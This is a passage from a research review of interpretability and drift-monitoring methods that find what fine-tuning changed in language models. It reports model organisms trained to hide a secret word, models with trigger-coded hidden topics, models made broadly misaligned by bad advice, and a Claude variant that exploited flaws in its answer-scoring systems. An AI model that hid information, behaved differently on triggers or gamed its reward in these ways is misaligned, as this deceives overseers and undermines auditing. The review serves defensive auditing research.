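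Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward because they already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and fine-tuned only briefly. As a partial test of a harder case, they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. But an investigator who didn't know about the misbehaviour would have had to recognise these latents by their labels, because steering reveals a latent's importance only if the investigator knows which behaviour to measure.

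### Change and cause

Looking only at the latents that increased can miss part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents that fell most after the same kind of fine-tuning. The one that fell furthest is normally active at the start of the assistant's answers and on explanatory text. Raising it in the misaligned models brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1%. However, many of the latents that were best at restoring good behaviour did little to cause bad behaviour when lowered in the original model. Steering in only one direction can therefore give a misleading idea of a latent's role. Here the fall in the assistant latent seems to have removed a protection, while the toxic persona latent caused the misbehaviour.

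Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out a more basic problem. The latents that change most need not cause the behaviour of interest, so choosing 1,000 by size of change may exclude the most important ones before any steering takes place. They instead estimate each latent's effect on a particular answer as

−(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

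where a is the current activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on that answer, which measures how the answer's probability responds to small changes in the activation. The estimate is large if the latent's direction is unusually active and also makes the answer more likely.

In a linear model with weights w, a shift Δ changes the output by w·Δ. This method uses the gradient in place of w, which gives only an approximation because the gradient can change as the activation changes.

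The researchers sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts from one fine-tuned model, and ranked the latents by the difference in estimated effect. The top 100 included more latents that could steer the behaviour than the 100 with the largest activation differences. The same was true for a model that undesirably validated users' beliefs. The method doesn't need the original model, but it does need examples of the misbehaviour. It explains why a model gives certain answers, which may differ from what fine-tuning changed.

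### Rebuilding the change

Steering with one latent tests part of an explanation. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) test how much of a change the whole explanation can reproduce. They compare "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, with the base models they came from.

Their explanation consists of 5 to 15 vectors and a rule, taken from the thinking model, for when to use them. Each vector makes the base model perform a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The base model writes the text. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, a small SAE classifies the thinking model's activation, and the researchers add the corresponding vector to the base model's activations.

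They then measure how much of the difference in accuracy this recovers. On a test of school mathematics problems, one base model got 71.5% right, its thinking version got 93.4%, and the rebuilt version got 90.7%. The recovery is

(90.7 − 71.5) / (93.4 − 71.5) ≈ 88%

This resembles PercentExplained, but it measures behaviour instead of distance. The average was 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, and about 10% for four models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly taught the models when to use skills they already had, whereas imitation taught them new skills.

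The controls support the first conclusion. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the rebuilt model worse than the base model, and choosing among the real vectors at random recovered only 20% to 28%. The second conclusion is less certain, because low recovery could also mean the method failed to find the right vectors. The rebuilt model needs the thinking model to run alongside it to determine when to intervene, so a high score doesn't mean a few vectors contain everything the thinking model learned.

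### Models with no common ancestor

All the comparisons so far have used two versions of one model. Separately trained models have different axes, and their activations may have different numbers of dimensions, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's is meaningless or impossible. A crosscoder can still compare them because it has a separate encoder matrix and separate decoder vectors for each model.

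Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match up stretches of text. They also changed the crosscoder to reserve some latents for each model. A latent reserved for Llama has no decoder vector for Qwen, which removes the pressure to make it shared.

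Jiralerspong and Bricken checked the method on simulated activations with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one of the two models. It found more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but it generally also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts reported as exclusive. They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a difference may be worse than checking a false one.

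In the real models, they found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Steering with the Qwen latent increased or decreased censorship of sensitive topics, and steering with the Llama latent produced claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, they found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

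This is good evidence that the latents affect their own models, but it doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. To test that, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's without using the crosscoder. They used the map to translate each latent's vector, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. The effects failed to transfer more often for latents from the reserved groups than for the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder.

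A transfer may still fail because the map is inaccurate. The map minimises the average squared error, and a rare concept contributes little to that average, so the map may translate it poorly. Reserving latents also guarantees that some will be labelled "exclusive". Even with two copies of one model, the crosscoder would probably use them, since they would still help to reconstruct the activations. No one had planted a difference between Llama and Qwen, so only the study's simulation has known answers.

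The same approach should work for image encoders, and in some ways it would be easier. Each encoder produces one vector per photo, so there are no tokens to match, and people can label a latent by looking at the photos that activate it. If only one encoder recorded glasses, a glasses latent should have a long decoder vector for that encoder and a very short one for the other. The pairs of edited bird photos described earlier could test whether a latent is specific to one encoder. If a latent for striped bellies is, adding stripes to a photo should move that encoder's embedding along the latent's direction, and a classifier trained on the other encoder's embeddings should fail to detect the stripes.

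### Explaining the change itself

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that the field needs new standards. An explanation of one model can't show what is new in it. Comparing explanations of two models shows how they differ, but not whether that difference caused the change in behaviour or came from this particular fine-tuning. They want an explanation to start from a measured change in behaviour and to take into account both models and how the second was produced from the first.

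They set out ten requirements for an explanation. Among other things, it should hold up when prompts are reworded, pass a causal test, suggest a way to reverse the change, and be specific to the fine-tuning in question. To test specificity, they recommend a placebo, a model fine-tuned the same way on harmless data.

To illustrate this, they fine-tuned several models on bad medical advice, reporting the most detail for a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the original model recommended urgent care 29% of the time. Training on bad advice lowered this rate by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval). A control model trained on correct advice showed no significant change.

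These results are a convincing reason to compare models. In one prompt, "headache" had the most influence on the fine-tuned model's answer, but the influence of "mild" had grown most, which is consistent with a model that plays down symptoms. Of the 20 SAE latents that changed most, eight had become less active, and none of them were among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active latents. Someone who looked only at that model would have missed them, just as a list of only the latents that increased misses GPT-4o's assistant latent.

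The causal evidence is weaker than it looks. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations at the third-to-last layer with the original model's raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 points, while doing the same at an early layer had no significant effect. But only two layers remain after the third-to-last, so the patched activations contain the results of most of the original model's computation. We would expect patching there to restore some of the original behavior even if fine-tuning made the important changes in much earlier layers.

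Ciaperoni and colleagues labelled the SAE latents by hand but did not steer with them, so the labels have no causal test. They labelled one latent that fell "Acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures" and one that rose "Poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury emergencies". These labels are so similar that it is hard to see how they explain a model that recommends urgent care less often.

They are right that subtracting two explanations is not enough, but some earlier work did more than that. Wang and colleagues started from a measured change in behaviour, compared bad-advice models with good-advice ones, and steered with the same latents they had labelled. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's results also limit the claim that explanations need two models, since someone who only wants to stop a known misbehaviour can find useful latents in a single model.

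The placebo seems the most useful requirement and would be easy to add to existing tests. For Delta-Crosscoder, it would mean fine-tuning Llama on correct medical advice and running the method again. If the top latents still involved harmful advice or refusals, finding them in the bad-advice model would be weak evidence of what the bad advice had changed.

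## Fine-tuned models with known changes: putting activation differences into words

Crosscoders and SAEs break a change into latents, which someone then has to label. Other methods describe the change directly in text, without a dictionary of latents. They often use a verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activation vectors. Researchers test these methods on the same kinds of model organism, mainly Taboo models, which are trained to hide a secret word, and emergent-misalignment models, which are fine-tuned on bad advice about one subject.

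### The Activation Difference Lens

The simplest method needs no extra training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtract the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, then average the differences across samples at each of the first five token positions.

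Averaging activation differences over many texts removes most of what is specific to each text. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector of length 0.5 to every activation, plus a change of length 5 whose direction varies randomly from text to text. In a single difference, the constant part is a tenth as long as the random part. In the average over 10,000 texts, the random part shrinks to about 0.05, while the constant part stays at 0.5.

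The researchers interpret this average in two ways. First, they write a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word, and insert the average vector where the next word would go. The model tends to continue with words related to the vector. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they use the average to steer the fine-tuned model. They asked a model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and with steering it produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.

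They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. Another model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. The agent identified at least the broad purpose of the fine-tuning (a grade of 2 or more) for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents identified details less often, with the first reaching a grade of 4 for 30% of the organisms and the second for 1%.

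The lens can only show what fine-tuning adds to nearly every text. If a model behaves differently only after a rare phrase, the change may well be absent from those 10,000 samples.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

The fine-tuned model's weights contain the whole change, including behaviour that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own change. They first fine-tune thousands of copies of one model, each in a known way. They then train a single adapter A to minimise

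average of −log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

where Mᵢ + A is the i-th fine-tuned copy with the adapter added, q is a fixed question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and yᵢ is the correct answer for that copy. Since q and A are the same every time, the adapter can only succeed by using the differences between the copies.

In the main test, each copy had a hidden topic that it brought up only when the prompt began with a specific code. One copy of Qwen3-8B, for example, mentioned American basketball in its answers after the right code and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. For Qwen3-4B, answers given with the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 when the prompt didn't include the code, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned models directly. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead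 of the code.

A second adapter, trained to produce the headline behind a set of 100 fine-tuning stories, scored 4.22. Neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as with no adapter. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the code itself, and it got none of 100 right in any of five models. An investigator would therefore need to guess what kind of change to look for, then create thousands of examples of it. The researchers think more varied training data might help but have not shown this.

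### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, aim for something more general, a language model that accepts activation vectors as part of its prompt and answers any question about them. The prompt contains a placeholder for each vector. In an early layer, the researchers add the vector v to the placeholder's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

This formula scales every vector to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of a change but not its size. If fine-tuning on harmless data left only a small, random difference, the formula would scale it up to the same length as a large one, and the oracle would probably still produce a description.

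From about a million examples, the oracle learns to answer questions about the instructions a model received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and give the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. All the activations come from the original model, so the training data includes none from fine-tuned models and no activation differences.

Even so, the oracles could extract some hidden information from fine-tuned models. In a test on 20 Taboo models, an oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle's input was the fine-tuned models' activations, with nothing subtracted.

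The researchers used activation differences for six models trained on bad advice. They gave each difference to an oracle with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" and passed the answer to the agent from the lens study. The oracle and the lens both averaged about 2 out of 5, which means the agent typically identified the subject of the advice but not that the advice was bad. There may have been little more to find, because half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat and only one of the six models had become broadly misaligned.

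### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's answer depends on someone asking a useful question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the question. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into a vector ĥ. The verbalizer's reward is the negative squared error:

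r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

If we rescale both vectors to the same standard length and average the error over the coordinates, this becomes

r = −2(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 if ĥ is perpendicular to h, and −4 if it points the opposite way. During training, the verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to rebuild activations from these texts.

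The reward ensures that a text carries information the reconstructor can use, so a vague sentence that fits every activation would score badly. But the text doesn't have to be true, complete or even readable, and a private code between the two models would score just as well as plain English.

The reward, like an ordinary crosscoder's loss, also gives little incentive to capture small parts of an activation. Suppose a secret word accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length. A text that leads to a perfect reconstruction of everything else has a cosine similarity of 0.995 and a reward of about −0.01. Adding the secret word could therefore improve the reward by only about 0.01, on a scale that runs down to −4.

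The verbalizer's text is readable mainly because of how training begins. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of text snippets, and first taught the two models to convert between activations and these summaries. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from this starting point. From the summaries, the reconstructor typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60% to 80%.

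The researchers checked for a private code by reordering the points in the texts, paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the usable information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, also describes a test of NLAs on a harder model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and an auditing agent had to find the motive behind them. Agents with NLAs but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. These rates are low, but the answer was much more abstract than a secret word. The NLA also had an advantage because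 it started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge.

### Why a difference is an unusual input

NLAs are trained on single activations, and a model's activations tend to share a large common part. Suppose each activation has length 20 and is the sum of a shared vector of length 16 and an individual part of length 12 at right angles to it. Every activation then has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the shared vector. Subtracting one activation from another cancels the shared vector, so the NLA receives an input unlike anything in its training data.

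In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether NLAs can handle activation differences, using the published NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Llama 3.3 70B.

The first test used word analogies. A verbalizer that handles vector arithmetic sensibly should turn the activation for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" into a text that mentions "queen". Across 30,176 combinations, using activations from the word's own position, the texts included the right answer 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. For Llama, the rate was 93% with activations from one token later. The texts almost never included the subtracted word.

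The verbalizer might produce "queen" from "woman" by association, so the researchers looked only at analogies where the third word's activation never produced the answer by itself. The combined vector still produced the answer 77% to 82% of the time.

This is good evidence that NLAs can describe combined vectors, but weaker evidence that they can describe differences. Adding two activations and subtracting a third leaves one copy of the part they share, so the combined vector still resembles an ordinary activation in that respect.

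### Reusing an NLA after fine-tuning

Training a new NLA for every fine-tuned version of a model would be impractical, because reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors for the larger Gemma model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore measured how well the existing NLAs reconstruct fine-tuned models' activations.

For light fine-tuning, the NLAs mostly worked as well as before. On Qwen's Taboo models, the variance explained rose by 8 to 12 percentage points. Llama was the exception, with falls of 24 to 39 points on prompts about the secret word and 6 to 10 points on neutral prompts, but its NLA still did about as well as the Qwen NLA did on the original Qwen model. The original NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly code, because reconstruction was so poor.

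The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning moved the activations, as a share of the usual variance between neutral prompts. Llama's activations moved furthest on prompts about the secret word, with a median of 0.72. The researchers suggest checking this distance before reusing an NLA, which is sensible and takes little effort.

However, an NLA could reconstruct the activations fairly well and still lose everything that fine-tuning added. On neutral prompts, fine-tuning moved the Qwen Taboo models' activations by a median of only 0.09 in these units. An NLA that explains 70% of the variance has an error of 0.30, more than three times as large. This is a good reason to verbalize the difference directly.

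### Recovering the planted changes

For this test, the researchers used 20 Taboo versions of each of the four models and 20 neutral prompts, such as a request for a trivia quiz about mountains. They generated four texts from each activation difference and counted a success if any of the four contained the secret word.

They recovered the word for most of the organisms, though often at only some token positions. The best positions generally came before the user's prompt, in the fixed instructions and formatting that begin every conversation. A language model's activation at one token doesn't depend on later tokens, so these differences are the same for every prompt. An auditor could therefore examine them without designing prompts or generating text with the fine-tuned model.

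In practice, an auditor would not know which word to look for. Up to 19 positions with four texts each give a secret word many chances to appear, but the texts also contain many other words the auditor could choose. In the controls for Qwen, "book" appeared in 40% of the results for models with a different secret word, and "song" was also common, so the NLA's success on the "book" model is weak evidence. Most other words appeared much more often for the model trained on them than for the other models.

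Bad advice is harder to score because no single word is the answer. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, using the agent and the 1-to-5 grades from the lens study. They trained a new activation oracle for the comparison. The agent that only questioned the models could send them five prompts, and the other agents sent none.

| Training data | Lens | Oracle | NLA | Questioning the models alone |
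|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods did better on average than just questioning the models. Their ranking is less certain, because it changes from row to row and the test covers only three versions of one small model. For example, the oracle was best on financial advice but barely beat questioning on medical advice.

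The NLA's texts often contained useful information that the agent overlooked. One began "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Genre and format labels like these appeared in nearly every text, while the subject of the fine-tuning appeared in only some. The agent treated the repeated labels as the main finding and rarely mentioned the bad advice in its conclusion.

These labels probably come from the summaries used at the start of an NLA's training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude to consider genre, style and structure when writing them, and observed that the summaries' style persisted through reinforcement learning. Genre, style and structure help predict the next word of a web page but are mostly irrelevant when comparing two models.

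### Training on differences

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also continued training two of the NLAs on differences. They used six Taboo models for training, seven for choosing the settings and seven for the final test, and mixed in word analogies so that the NLAs would keep their existing abilities. The new reward was

r = −2(1 − cos(h, ĥ)) + α × (1 if the text names the target, otherwise 0)

where h is now the difference or combined vector, and the target is the secret word or the analogy's answer. In the main runs α was 1, so naming the target was worth as much as raising the cosine similarity by 0.5. This makes up for the small incentive that the original reward gives to mention a secret word.

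On the seven test models, the share of texts that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for the smaller Gemma model. The Qwen NLA mostly named each wrong word in fewer than 2% of texts, so it was not simply listing common nouns. However, it began to mention "snow" in up to 12.6% of the texts for some other models, and it still rarely named "flag" or "flame" when they were the right words.

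The result depended on the reward. With α at 0.5, the Qwen NLA learned to describe a guessing game for nearly every input but showed little lasting improvement at finding the word. Even the successful version became less likely to mention that the model was hiding something.

All the test models played the same game as the training models, so the results don't show whether the gain carries over to other kinds of change. The lack of transfer between Diff Interpretation Tuning's two adapters suggests that it might not. A natural next step would be to test the improved Qwen NLA on the bad-advice models.

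### Invented details

Verbalizers often make false statements as confidently as true ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, its NLA produced the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles also often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little information, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty.

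Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's claims about a text's general theme were right more often than its claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. Deleting true claims also worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to test individual claims. Anthropic recommends reading an NLA's output for its themes and confirming any finding by another method.

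These checks are less useful for activation differences. A reader can compare an NLA's description of a single activation with the prompt that produced it, but the difference between two models' activations on the same prompt doesn't correspond to any text, so there is nothing to compare the description with. Repetition can also mislead, as the genre labels show.

Better reconstruction did not reduce the rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat during Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' training. In a harsher test on Qwen2.5-7B, they replaced Claude's initial summaries with deliberately false ones. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an NLA that started from sincere summaries. But a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the other NLA. Both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough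 for much of the reconstruction.

More encouragingly, when every initial summary in the same series of tests ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared early in reinforcement learning. Training therefore seems to remove statements that don't help reconstruction, but not false statements that do. These tests used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so larger NLAs may depend less on how they start.

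Steering is a stronger check. For the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the NLA's text to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which is good evidence that the rabbit in the original text reflected something the model was using. A similar edit could test a description of fine-tuning, for example by removing the mention of risky investments and checking whether the steered model gives safer advice.

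### Information that comes from elsewhere

A correct description may come from the prompt or the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than from anything specific to the model under study. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with questions such as which currency a country uses. A trained verbalizer averaged 64% when given Llama 3.1 8B's activations, and the same kind of model averaged 64% when given only the text of the prompt. Reconstructing the prompt from the activations and answering from that worked about as well for most of the questions.

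They then fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, so that the verbalizers could not have learned the answers beforehand. With made-up names and attributes, the verbalizers got nothing right. When the researchers instead taught the facts only to the verbalizer, its answers matched those facts on 12% to 45% of the questions, even though it was reading activations from a model that had never learned them. Some of these matches were probably lucky guesses, since each question had ten or fewer possible answers, but none of them described the model under study.

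Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with more broadly trained oracles, using invented people whose attributes could not be guessed from their names. The oracles for models with downloadable weights were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained models, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So an oracle can extract some knowledge that is in neither the prompt nor its own weights, though not reliably.

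The objection applies less to activation differences. Both models process the same prompt, so subtraction cancels much of what the two activations have in common, and the neutral prompts in these tests contain no clue to the planted change. Diff Interpretation Tuning avoids the problem by using the same question for every fine-tuned model. But a verbalizer can still default to words it produces often, as with "book". Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the texts for one fine-tuned model with those for others before interpreting them.

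### Are the planted changes too easy to find?

The most serious doubt concerns the model organisms, because Minder and colleagues argue that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually obvious traces. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking whatever the prompt. The average activation difference on unrelated text then reveals the subject almost immediately.

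To test this explanation, they replaced only one component of the fine-tuned model's activations, the one along the average difference from the original model's activations, with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried. Predictions on unrelated text got better in two of the three, as one would expect if the constant signal is a form of overfitting.

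Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably. Even one unrelated sample for every ten fine-tuning samples made a clear difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. This may be partly because the models learned less, since they also learned the planted false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. But ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

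Minder and colleagues also compared each organism with the base model from before chat training, instead of the chat model it came from. The total change was much larger and mostly unrelated to the planted facts, yet the agent identified those facts about as well as before. If a company's update combined broad retraining with a small amount of narrow data, the lens could be misleading, because it might describe the narrow part well and give little idea of the rest.

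The same effect may partly explain the results on Taboo models. The secret word appears in the activation differences before the user has typed anything, so it is a constant trace of this kind. Models whose behaviour changes only in certain situations may show no trace of the change at those positions.

The tests on mixed data are partly reassuring. Karvonen and colleagues' Taboo models were fine-tuned on data that was 90% general chat, and the oracle still found the word 21% of the time. On bad-advice models trained with half chat data, the oracle and the lens averaged only about 2, compared with 3.18 and 3.55 in Blasi Núñez and colleagues' study. The models and the oracles' training differed between the two studies, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the added chat data, but the gap is in the direction Minder's argument predicts.

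There is also some evidence from a change that arose in ordinary training, without anyone planting it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's texts referred to the language of the eventual answer long before the model began to write it, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led them to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later confirmed this by finding such examples. But this is one selected case, and the researchers already knew which behaviour they were trying to explain.

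## Embedding monitors in deployed systems and the people who use them

A monitoring tool typically gives the person running a deployed model a drift score, a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings and some sample inputs. They have to work out the explanation themselves, with no planted difference to look for.

### What the operator sees

Deepchecks' guide *Embeddings Drift* describes a tool that first reduces the embeddings' dimensions, by default with UMAP, which is designed to keep each point close to its original neighbours. The tool then trains a classifier to tell source from target and calculates a drift score from the classifier's AUC. For the plot, it uses UMAP again to reduce the embeddings to two dimensions. Moving the cursor over a point shows its original text.

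The guide's example compares two sets of tweets. A few clusters on the plot contain more target tweets than source tweets, and hovering over the points reveals clusters of motivational quotes. The user could not have learned this from the score alone, but still has to choose where to hover and work out what the tweets have in common.

Shortening the embeddings can hide a shift. PCA, the tool's other option, keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and these may not be the ones that changed. In the glasses example, the variance along the glasses direction is about 0.17 in the pooled collections. Suppose lighting and pose each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to glasses. If PCA kept only two directions, it would keep lighting and pose, and a classifier trained on them could not detect the rise in glasses.

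UMAP plots are also hard to read, because two dimensions can't preserve all the distances between long vectors, so the gap between two clusters may mean little. Gupta and colleagues plotted posts from internet newsgroups and found that a few posts on each topic landed outside their topic's cluster. They suggest that this is probably an error from reducing 1,536 dimensions to two, but that the encoder may instead have found real subgroups within the topics, which would look the same on the plot.

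### Measuring drift with clusters

In 2023, Gupta and colleagues proposed a drift score that is easier to trace back to particular inputs. They divide the source embeddings into k clusters and record the share p_j of the source in each one. They then assign every target embedding to the nearest of the same cluster centres, which gives new shares q_j. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which LatentDiff uses to rank latents. For two lists of shares, it is a sum over the clusters:

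JSD = ½ Σ [p_j log₂(p_j/m_j) + q_j log₂(q_j/m_j)], where m_j = (p_j + q_j)/2

Each cluster adds its own term to the score, and no term is negative, so an operator can see which clusters contribute most to the drift. Suppose ten clusters each hold 10% of the source. In the target, one grows to 28% and the other nine shrink to 8% each. The score is about 0.039 bits, and the cluster that grew accounts for 82% of it.

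To test the method, Gupta and colleagues changed the mix of topics in newsgroup posts and the mix of groups mentioned in online comments, and compared food reviews from different years. Using ten clusters and 300 coordinates, they measured how strongly the score responded to these differences with each of six ways of turning text into vectors. The score responded poorly with Word2vec in all three datasets. It was inconsistent with TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, and with BERT, an older language model. It did well with two OpenAI encoders and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, though none was always best. Adding clusters made the score more sensitive, but the benefit levelled off between six and ten clusters.

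Most of these tests changed how common a topic or group was, which suits a method based on clusters. The score depends only on the clusters' shares, so it misses changes within a cluster. If the clusters in the glasses example separated people by pose, and glasses were equally common in every pose, the share of wearers could triple without changing the score. Texts on a new topic also go to the nearest existing cluster, so the operator would see an old cluster grow, and a summary based on its old contents would not describe the new texts.

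### A drift alarm with a known cause

Gupta and colleagues' system had been running in Fiddler, a commercial monitoring platform, for 18 months when they described what they had learned. In one deployment, it monitored search queries on an online design platform. It compared 500,000 source queries with 1.3 million target queries from the next two and a half months, scoring the target one day at a time.

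The score rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster of queries that were either gibberish or not in English. Further investigation showed that the data pipeline had started handling these queries differently that week.

This case is better evidence than most dashboards can offer, because the pipeline change confirmed the cause without relying on the embeddings. It also shows how much the cluster left unexplained. Gibberish might come from automated traffic or from new customers' foreign-language queries, which a company would handle very differently. The cause here was neither, and nobody could have learned that from the queries alone. It is only one case, and the company that sells the monitoring system chose it.

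The platform's users wanted to know what each cluster meant, so Gupta and colleagues added representative examples and a list of each cluster's most distinctive words. They chose word lists because they were informative and took little time or computation to produce. They also added UMAP plots for users to explore, but kept the cluster score for alerts because a plot has no threshold to trigger an alert.

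### Splitting text drift into three kinds

An operator who still has the texts can also measure changes that already have names. Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, divide text drift into three kinds:

- Vocabulary drift is a change in how often content words appear.
- Structural drift is a change in syntax.
- Semantic drift is a change in meaning that word frequencies don't capture, such as an old word acquiring a new sense.

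They used these measures to predict how accurate models would be on unfamiliar text. Some models judged whether a text was positive or negative, and others judged whether one sentence followed from another. On average, the predictions had 16.8% less error than those from earlier drift measures, and 47.7% less than those from distances between a fine-tuned model's embeddings. For example, if predictions from embedding distances were typically off by 10 percentage points, predictions from the three measures would be off by about 5.

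The embedding distances were much better than the named measures at ranking individual texts by how likely the model was to get them right. This may be because the embeddings come from a model trained for the task, so the distances reflect how much a text differs from what that model was trained on. An operator might therefore use the named measures to decide whether a whole month's data is a concern, and the embedding distances to pick out texts for review.

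These measures can predict well and still be an incomplete explanation. Knowing that vocabulary drift rose is more informative than a single embedding distance, but the operator still needs to know which words changed. A measure can also predict a fall in accuracy without identifying its cause, for instance if new vocabulary arrives along with a new kind of customer.

### Shifts that don't reach the output

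Chang and colleagues' measures are useful only if drift is related to accuracy. A particle physics study shows that a very large shift in an embedding space can have almost no effect on a model's output.

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider classify jets, sprays of particles from collisions, using models trained on simulated data. The simulations don't match reality exactly. *Mind the Gap* (Algren, Golling and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to correct such a mismatch. Both the source and target datasets were simulated, so the researchers knew how they differed. The target had a less precise simulated detector and a different setting in the underlying physics calculation. The researchers took 128-dimensional embeddings from a classifier that sorts jets into ten types, and trained neural networks to learn the optimal transport map from source to target.

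The corrected source still differed from the target, although two checks showed little difference. The five directions with the most variation lined up closely in the plots, and a classifier trained to tell the original source from the target could barely tell the corrected source from the target. But when the researchers trained a new classifier on the corrected source and the target, it separated them almost perfectly. The map had either left some differences in place or introduced new ones.

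Algren and colleagues repeated the test at the last 128-dimensional layer before the output, where the new classifier's AUC was about 0.5, no better than chance. The layers in between had removed the difference, and they conclude that the difference didn't matter for classifying jets. The scores that physicists compute from the model's outputs also matched the target much better after the correction.

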